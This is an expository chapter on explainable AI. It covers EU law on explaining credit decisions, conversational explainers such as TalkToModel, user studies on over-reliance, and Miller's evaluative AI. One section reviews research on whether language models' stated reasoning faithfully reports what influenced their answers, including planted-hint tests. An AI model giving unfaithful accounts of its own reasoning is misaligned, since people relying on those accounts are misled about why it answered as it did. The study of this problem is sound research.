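European law now partly specifies what an explanation must give the person who receives it. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. The contract would have cost her 10 euros a month, according to the Swiss legal commentary site CDBF. She asked how the company had reached its assessment, and after several rounds of proceedings the case came before an administrative court in Vienna. The court thought she should receive at least the data behind the score, the mathematical formula and the specific values in her case. It referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025 in case C-203/22.

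According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the automated decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court rejected the full causal account for much the same reason as Miller did.

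The CJEU also considered contrast. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the court said it "could be appropriate" to tell the data subject how far different data would have led to a different result. The wording makes this one acceptable way of being clear, though some commentators present it as a duty. The bank might tell the loan applicant, for example, that it would have lent to her if her credit use had been below 40 per cent.

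The Court is stricter than Miller about truth. It requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can contest the result. An explanation that reconciled her to the refusal but cited the wrong cause would neither describe that procedure nor help her contest the result. She could seldom detect the error herself, especially if the company claimed that its method was a trade secret. CDBF notes that the company may then still have to disclose the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

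## TalkToModel and explanation by conversation

In Madumal and colleagues' board-game study, a researcher wrote the replies that players thought came from a program. TalkToModel automates the researcher's role for models that make predictions from tables of data. Users type questions about such a model, and the program answers by running explanation methods on it. Slack, Krishna and colleagues designed it for people who don't know which explanation method to choose or how to interpret the result. They described it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

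### One question, from words to answer

Suppose a doctor is examining a model that predicts diabetes and asks for the three most important features for people older than thirty-five. A language model translates her question into a query in a small formal language:

filter age greater than 35 and topk 3

The first half selects the patients, and the second ranks the features and returns the top three. Other operations change a feature's value, rerun the model, search for counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's mistakes.

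For each dataset, TalkToModel builds a grammar that allows only the feature names in the table and the numbers in the user's question. While the language model writes a query, the program sets the probability of every ungrammatical continuation to zero. The language model therefore can't invent a feature, though it can still choose the wrong one. To train the language model, the developers wrote 687 templates with blanks that the program fills with names and values from the dataset, making 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries.

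The program then runs the query and puts the result into a prewritten sentence. For patients over 30, for example, it lists glucose as the most important feature, followed by a measure of family history. The sentence repeats the age condition so the doctor can check which group the answer covers.

She might then ask "What if they were twenty years older?" without specifying a group. The query language has separate operations for retrieving the last filter and the last analysis. If the last filter referred to an earlier one, the program follows the references back. It can then add twenty years to each patient's age and rerun the model.

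### Choosing among explanations

Explanation methods often rank features differently, so TalkToModel compares five candidates: an approximate version of SHAP, and LIME with four settings for how large an area around the patient it considers. It adds small random amounts to the feature that a candidate ranks first and records how far the model's output moves. It repeats this with the top two features together, then the top three, up to half of all the features. The candidate's score is

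Σₖ (1/*N*) Σₙ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + *ε*ₙ ⊙ *m*ₖ)|,

where *m*ₖ is 1 for the top *k* features and 0 for the rest, so that the noise *ε*ₙ affects only the top *k*, and *N* is 10,000. The highest score wins, and near-ties go to the explanation that changes less when the input changes slightly.

In an invented example with four features, disturbing glucose moves the output by 0.10 on average, disturbing body mass index (BMI) moves it by 0.04, and disturbing both moves it by 0.12. A candidate that ranks glucose first and BMI second scores 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22, while the opposite order scores 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16.

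Slack and colleagues report that this selection did better than any single method in almost every test on three datasets. But the tests also perturbed the features and measured the change in output, so they largely repeat the criterion the program uses to choose. The score also ignores the sign of each feature's effect, so two explanations with the same ranking but opposite directions would tie. The selection therefore does not remove the weakness that the impossibility theorem exposes. For questions about direction, TalkToModel can instead change the feature and rerun the model.

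The developers also checked their query language against 31 typical questions that other researchers had collected from designers of AI products, and found that it could express 30. Some of the translations are loose. For example, "Why is this instance not predicted to be Q?" becomes a request for feature scores for class Q, whereas Peter Lipton's condition requires a list of differences.

### The original evaluation

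To test the translation, the researchers wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paid people to reword them. The best language model produced exactly the right query for 76.8 per cent of the diabetes questions, 66.4 per cent of those about reoffending and 63.5 per cent of those about credit. When a question needed a combination of operations not in the training data, the figures fell to 51.2, 24.1 and 44.6 per cent. GPT-J, a larger language model that saw only a few examples in its prompt, never exceeded 45 per cent overall.

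The researchers then compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source tool with tabs, charts and menus. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, most with no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool, such as how many people the model wrongly predicted to have diabetes. The published accuracy figures leave out questions that participants marked "could not determine", so the share of all questions answered correctly is the accuracy multiplied by the completion rate.

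| Group and tool | Questions completed | Correct among those completed | Correct among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |
| Professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 82 per cent found the conversation easier and 73 per cent said they would be more likely to use it in future. Only 54 per cent of the professionals said they would be more likely to use it, although they had correctly answered every question they completed with TalkToModel. One explained that he would rather look at the data himself than get an answer within seconds.

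Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them, users had to find the right tab, select the patient and sort the list. The study therefore shows that people can look up facts about a model more easily by asking for them than by using a dashboard, but it did not test whether they could tell when the model was wrong.

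The researchers also report that the conversation failed on only six of more than 1,000 messages, which seems hard to reconcile with the translation scores. The study's questions may have been easier, and an inexact query can still produce a useful answer. But because the grammar makes every query valid, a mistranslation usually produces a fluent answer to a different question, and users may not notice.

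### What newer language models changed

TalkToModel's language model had to be trained for each new dataset. Current language models can read a description of each available function and reply with the name and inputs of the one to run. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to replace the conversational part of TalkToModel with a general language model of eight billion parameters, and keeps TalkToModel's prediction model and explanation methods.

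Thirty laypeople tried both versions on the diabetes data. They answered 92.1 per cent of questions correctly with the new version and 59.0 per cent with the original. With the new version, they also needed about half as many messages per correct answer (1.32 against 2.70). The original did worse than in its own evaluation, perhaps because the new study deliberately included questions that took several turns to answer.

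The new version also writes its own answers instead of filling in templates, so it can misreport a result. On two sets of test questions, 6.4 and 8.5 per cent of its answers were not fully faithful to what the function had returned. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, avoid this risk by never showing the results to the language model. The language model chooses the functions and writes a sentence about what it will do, and the program displays the results through templates. Withholding the results also keeps patients' records away from the company that runs the language model, but the language model then can't help anyone interpret them.

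Barbu and colleagues compared their assistant with a dashboard that offered the same explanation methods for a model of heart disease. They had only five usable participants, so the results are anecdotal. When asked which feature mattered most for one patient, four of the five answered correctly with the assistant, but with the dashboard all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The participants saw advantages in both tools, and the three the researchers interviewed wanted a combination.

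### Conversation and better decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation improves decisions. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. Others could also explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, or typed questions to an assistant built on GPT-4. The last two columns of percentages below cover cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed.

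| Form of explanation | Correct decisions | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | Average time for the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group would have done better by copying the AI. But all three forms of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and the GPT-4 chat did so significantly more than the dashboard. The chat also took almost three times as long as using the advice alone. Part of the extra time may be due to a rule requiring participants to view at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation.

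The abstract says conversation can improve understanding, but the paper's planned test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted chats. The GPT-4 group did worse than the others on an objective measure, which compared the three features participants considered most important with SHAP's ranking. This measure treats SHAP's ranking as correct, so it shows whether people absorbed the explanation rather than whether they understood the model.

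In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a transparent additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data and showed its curves to 42 people. Half could also question an assistant based on a language model, and the others had a fixed page of questions and answers. After a practice phase with feedback, participants made predictions without either aid.

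The chat group answered 50 per cent of questions about the model correctly, compared with 47 per cent for the other group, and identified 34 per cent of the model's weak regions, compared with 31 per cent. The chat group's predictions were off by an average of 101 rentals, and the other group's by 98. None of these differences was significant. Both groups beat the model, whose average error was 121, but they may have learned to do so from the feedback. The sample is small, and the researchers suspect that many participants made little use of the assistant.

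Some results are more favourable. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) compared a conversation about a static explanation with a reading session, and suggests that conversation can improve understanding, acceptance and trust. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested written explanations from a language model, without a conversation, on questions from the American law school admission test. People answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly with these explanations and 48.5 per cent with the AI's answer alone. The AI was right on 60 per cent. With the explanations, people accepted 89.2 per cent of the AI's correct answers and correctly answered 47.5 per cent of the questions it got wrong.

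A written argument may have helped so much on law school questions because each question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. But this cannot be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on questions from the same test. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and persuasive explanations made people slower. Conversation clearly helps people find information about a model, but the evidence that it helps them decide when to overrule the model is much weaker.

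### Reporting a result or guessing one

Suppose the refused loan applicant asks the bank's chatbot whether she would have got the loan if she had been using 38 per cent of her credit limit. The chatbot could rerun the bank's model with that figure and report that the estimate reaches 60 per cent. Or it could read her application and the refusal, draw on what it has learned about banks in general, and write that lower credit use would probably have been enough. The two answers might be almost identical, and in this case both would be right. But if the model relied on her postcode, only a chatbot that can run the model could find this out.

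The same chatbot can both report a function's output and answer without running one. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues built, the language model first determines whether a question requires a function, and if not, it answers from what it learned in training. If it misses a question that does require a function, the user gets a guess instead of a report. Barbu and colleagues' assistant lists the functions it runs so that users can see the difference, but some confusion remains. One participant, when asked to describe the model that predicted heart disease, described the language model in the chat window.

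Nguyen and colleagues also criticise ECHO, another conversational system, because it relies on people to make the language model try again until its answer satisfies them. This favours plausible answers. A user who already believes that her credit use was the problem may stop at the first answer that agrees with her.

A chatbot can accurately report an explanation method's result and still mislead the user if the method is flawed. If SHAP gives an irrelevant feature the highest score, a chatbot that repeats the score accurately passes Nguyen and colleagues' test of faithfulness, because the test only checks whether the chatbot's words match the function's result.

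### When a language model explains its own answers

People also ask language models to explain their own answers. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, and no separate method checks it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

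Researchers can plant a hint to test whether such an explanation omits something that influenced the answer. They give a language model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its stated reasons mention the remark. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment that gave such hints to three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Their stated reasons were substantially more faithful than those of models without this training.

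The test detects only the omission of a cause that the researchers planted. A model could mention the user's opinion and still leave out something else that affected its answer. *Lie to Me* also cites a study that found stated reasoning was frequently unfaithful on ordinary questions without planted hints. Another approach is to shorten the written reasoning or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. According to work that *Lie to Me* reviews, faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on exam questions doesn't guarantee a good result on loan decisions.

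### Tests beyond fluency

A conversational explainer has to turn a user's question into a request with the right function and inputs. Nguyen and colleagues' accuracy figures of 86 to 96 per cent measure only whether the language model chose the right function, so a request about the wrong patient could still count as correct. Barbu and colleagues required the function and its inputs to be right. On their 343 test messages, the best of six language models succeeded 89.8 per cent of the time and the worst 72.0 per cent.

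The explainer should also give the same answer when someone rewords the question. Average accuracy can hide such failures. TalkToModel's test set had about four versions of each diabetes question. If errors were independent, a system that translated 76.8 per cent of the versions correctly would get all four right for only 35 per cent of the questions (0.768⁴). The true figure may be higher, because errors probably cluster on difficult questions, but to measure it researchers must count the questions for which every version was translated correctly.

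Barbu and colleagues' benchmark includes several types of messages that the system should respond to by asking a clarifying question or admitting that it can't answer. The table compares the best score for each type with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's, the language model used in their user study.

| Type of message | Test messages | Best of six models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | 33 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
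| Request with missing information | 34 | 91.2% | 82.4% |
| Request the system doesn't support | 25 | 92.0% | 64.0% |
| Request that conflicts with the conversation | 15 | 86.7% | 13.3% |

Gemini handled rewordings well but seldom stopped when a request conflicted with what the user had said before. Some of the other models silently chose patient 0 or 1 when the user had not specified one. Some also responded to questions about treatment by running explanations of the diagnosis, which could make users think the system could give medical advice.

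A question is harder to handle when the system supports it but the result can't answer it. If the applicant has only a feature score and asks whether using less credit would help, the chatbot should rerun the model or, if it can't, say that it can't answer. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses conversation to correct people who read more into an explanation than it supports. To test a chatbot for this, researchers would have to include questions for which the explanation suggests an answer that the model's behaviour contradicts.

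## Evidence in place of recommendations

A conversation about a model usually starts after the model has given its answer, so the person still has to accept or reject a recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, sees this as one reason explanations have done so little to improve decisions. He proposes evaluative AI, in which the system shows the evidence for and against each option the person is considering. The person makes the decision, and the system need not recommend anything.

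Miller compares the two arrangements to imaginary friends named Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to decide, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you reasons for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. In a poll at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The poll didn't test which friend would lead people to better decisions.

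### How experts decide

Miller starts from abductive reasoning, the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of how people explain an observation. A person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible causes and looks for evidence for and against each one. Klein and colleagues found that expert decision-makers use intuition to narrow the options to a few and then examine these one at a time.

Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

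On this view, a tool should let the expert make the first guess and then help her test it. An explained recommendation instead supplies the guess and gives reasons for it. Even the contrastive explanations that Miller's earlier review favoured give reasons for the machine's answer and against the others. Miller also disagrees with researchers who want to make people suppress their intuition, since experts' intuition is often good.

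His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that chooses among seven conditions. In the usual arrangement, it might report basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and list the features behind that answer. The doctor then has to judge both the tool's reasoning and what the patient has. If she suspects melanoma, the tool can explain why it chose carcinoma, but it gives her no evidence for melanoma. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this approach "recommend and defend".

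With evaluative AI, the tool highlights three plausible conditions and the doctor picks one to examine. The evidence for carcinoma is that the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour, is scarred and sometimes bleeds. The evidence against it is that the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour. The doctor then looks at the evidence on melanoma, adds what she knows from examining the patient, and makes the diagnosis.

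### The weight of evidence

One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *e*, it is

weight = ln [*P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*)].

The weight is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when the evidence counts against it. By Bayes' rule, adding the weight to the logarithm of the old odds gives the logarithm of the new odds.

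Suppose a finding occurs in 60 per cent of patients with a disease and 20 per cent of those without it. The ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the weight is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the odds of the disease were 1 to 4 beforehand (a probability of 20 per cent), the finding raises them to 3 to 4 (about 43 per cent). The finding is evidence for the disease, but the patient still probably doesn't have it. Users can't see this on a screen that shows only the weights, because the weights don't include how common the disease was to begin with.

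Suppose a second finding occurs in 30 per cent of patients with the disease and 60 per cent of those without it. Its ratio is 1/2 and its weight about −0.7, so the odds fall to 3 to 8, or 27 per cent. Adding the two weights is correct only if the findings are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it. If the second finding were the first one recorded under another name, counting it twice would raise the odds to 9 to 4 and the probability to 69 per cent, but the correct probability would still be 43 per cent.

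*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that applies this method to skin-cancer images, using concepts found in the image as evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards the New XAI* that the user should also be able to scale each weight by its importance. A doctor could then give a weight of zero to an irrelevant feature, such as dense hair in the image.

### Tests with house prices and incomes

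Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Each person saw six facts about each of 12 houses, such as its age and location. A naive Bayes model, which assumes that the features are independent, supplied the weights of evidence. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model's predictions were wrong for half of them.

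Participants divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The Brier score measures the squared gap between someone's confidence in an answer and whether it was right, so a lower score is better. Over-reliance here includes cases where a participant chose the same wrong answer as the model without being able to see its prediction. Under-reliance means choosing a different answer when the model was right.

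| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for one unnamed price | Evidence for all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time for the study | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw the evidence for all prices had significantly better Brier scores than the other two groups, and took no longer. The second group had a difficult task because nobody told them which price the evidence was about. When 95 further participants explained their choices in writing, those given this task often ignored the evidence and relied on the facts about the house. An earlier study by Gajos and Mamykina found that explanations without recommendations helped people, but Le and colleagues point out that its explanations were easier to connect to the answer.

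The result depends partly on how often the model was wrong. Compared with the first group, people who saw the evidence for all prices agreed with the model 20.6 percentage points less often when it was wrong and 6.6 points less often when it was right. Even if every avoided mistake had become a correct answer, showing this evidence would lower people's overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 76 per cent of the time. The study also had no group that worked without AI.

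*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included such a group in a preregistered experiment with 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. The evidence came from SHAP, with positive scores treated as evidence for a high income and negative scores as evidence against it. In the evaluative version, participants had to click one button to see the supporting evidence and another to see the opposing evidence.

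| Help from the AI | Brier score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence, always visible | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 s |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and with four estimates per person the scores are noisy. Still, evaluative AI had the worst average score, and people took significantly longer with it than with a plain recommendation. The model was only slightly more accurate than people without help, which left little room for improvement. The two studies also displayed the evidence differently, since Le and colleagues' participants saw it without asking.

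### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, suspected that how people judge evidence changes in ways that accuracy figures don't show. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between versions of the AI. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

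The researchers also calculated a threshold, which measures how much evidence people demand before they say yes:

*c* = −½ [*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false alarm rate)].

The hit rate is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false themes that they accept. *Z* converts a rate to its position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. Someone with a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false alarm rate of 16 per cent has a threshold of 0.5, while someone with rates of 69 and 31 per cent has a threshold of 0. If half of the themes are real, the first person is right 67 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent, but the second accepts almost twice as many false themes.

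The threshold was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation than for people who had no AI, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. For people who saw evidence without a recommendation, the drop of 0.09 was not significant. People without AI had a threshold of about 1.16, which means they were very reluctant to accept a theme, so recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. It would be harmful in the researchers' example of a forensic analyst, where a false alarm means accusing an innocent person.

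Experts working under time pressure did no better without recommendations. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 medical providers 12 simulated cases of injured children who might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI, even though the recommendation was occasionally wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the difference between the two versions was not significant either. Some participants liked checking their own decision against a recommendation, while others thought it lacked nuance and might bias them. The test was only partly relevant to Miller's proposal, because the display summarised the patient's condition and did not set out the case for and against each treatment.

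### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another remedy keeps the recommendation but makes people think about the problem first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one, people answered before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The 199 participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a substitute. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

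| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once, with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance considerably, though people with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did better under forcing when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right. By a rough calculation from these averages, when the AI was right, people who saw its advice at once were correct about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent under forcing. The figures combine three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly, so they do not isolate the effect of committing to an answer first.

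People found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. The evidence that people like the more effective designs less is mainly a correlation: the more people liked or trusted the version they used, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, it raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant.

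Miller regards cognitive forcing as Bluster's approach with a delay before the recommendation. The explanation still concerns only the machine's answer, so a doctor who had already settled on melanoma would get no help testing that diagnosis.

### Effort and one-sided searching

Miller concedes that evaluative AI makes people do more work and that they will probably like it less. People who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence. He replies that evaluative AI gives people more control over what they see, and that the evidence fits the way they already reason.

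Two studies found similar levels of engagement with evidence but interpreted them differently. In Kornowicz's experiment, 63 per cent of the evaluative group opened the evidence on both sides every time, and he describes their engagement as limited. *Show me the evidence* (2026), in which 208 people checked factual claims with help from an AI, reports that 64 per cent opened both available documents for every claim, and presents this as strikingly high. The documents were probably more useful to read than SHAP scores, because they were about the claim itself rather than about a model.

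People who choose which options to examine may look only for evidence that confirms their first idea. Rudolph's best trainees looked for opposing evidence on their own, but a tool that makes such evidence available cannot guarantee that others will look at it. Kornowicz's participants could have opened only one side, but most opened both within a few seconds. However, they had no professional opinion to defend, so a doctor who has already given a patient a diagnosis might behave differently. To help with this, Miller suggests that when the user names evidence for a hypothesis, the tool should point out any other hypothesis that the evidence supports, as well as the strongest evidence against the user's hypothesis.

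### Whether the evidence is faithful

Evidence for and against an option can be as unfaithful as any other post-hoc explanation. Miller expects existing methods, including feature scores, to supply much of this evidence, so their faults would carry over. For example, a misleading SHAP score for a neural network would still be misleading when presented as evidence against an option.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes to avoid this by making the evidence part of the model. It represents symptoms, diagnoses and treatments as arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has an initial weight between 0 and 1, and a formula combines the weights to give every option a final strength. In the paper's simplified example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. A doctor who disagrees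 can change a weight or add a counterargument and see how the ranking changes.

The program calculates the ranking from these arguments, so they accurately explain how it was produced. But the arguments may be wrong, and if a language model wrote them, they don't show why it chose those and left out others. The ranking could also act as a recommendation, since a busy doctor may just take the top option. Yin and colleagues describe the ranking as the system's preference and leave the decision to the doctor, but they have not tested the design with users.

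Evidence can mislead people even when it is faithful to the model. In a naive Bayes model with two options, the weights of evidence and the prior log odds add up to the model's log odds, so they explain its output completely. Le and colleagues used a model of this type with three options. For one house, all the model's evidence favoured a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the price was high. Withholding the model's prediction did not protect them, because all the evidence came from the same mistaken model.

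### Decisions without a person

Miller limits his proposal to important and fairly infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. A bank that automatically refuses thousands of applications has nobody to weigh the evidence, but it could still use evaluative AI for borderline cases, such as the applicant whose estimate was 55 per cent when she needed 60. The system would show a credit officer the evidence for repayment (her accounts in good standing) and the evidence against it (her late payments and credit use). The officer would also have to know how bad it is to refuse someone who would have repaid, compared with lending to someone who defaults. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help with that question.
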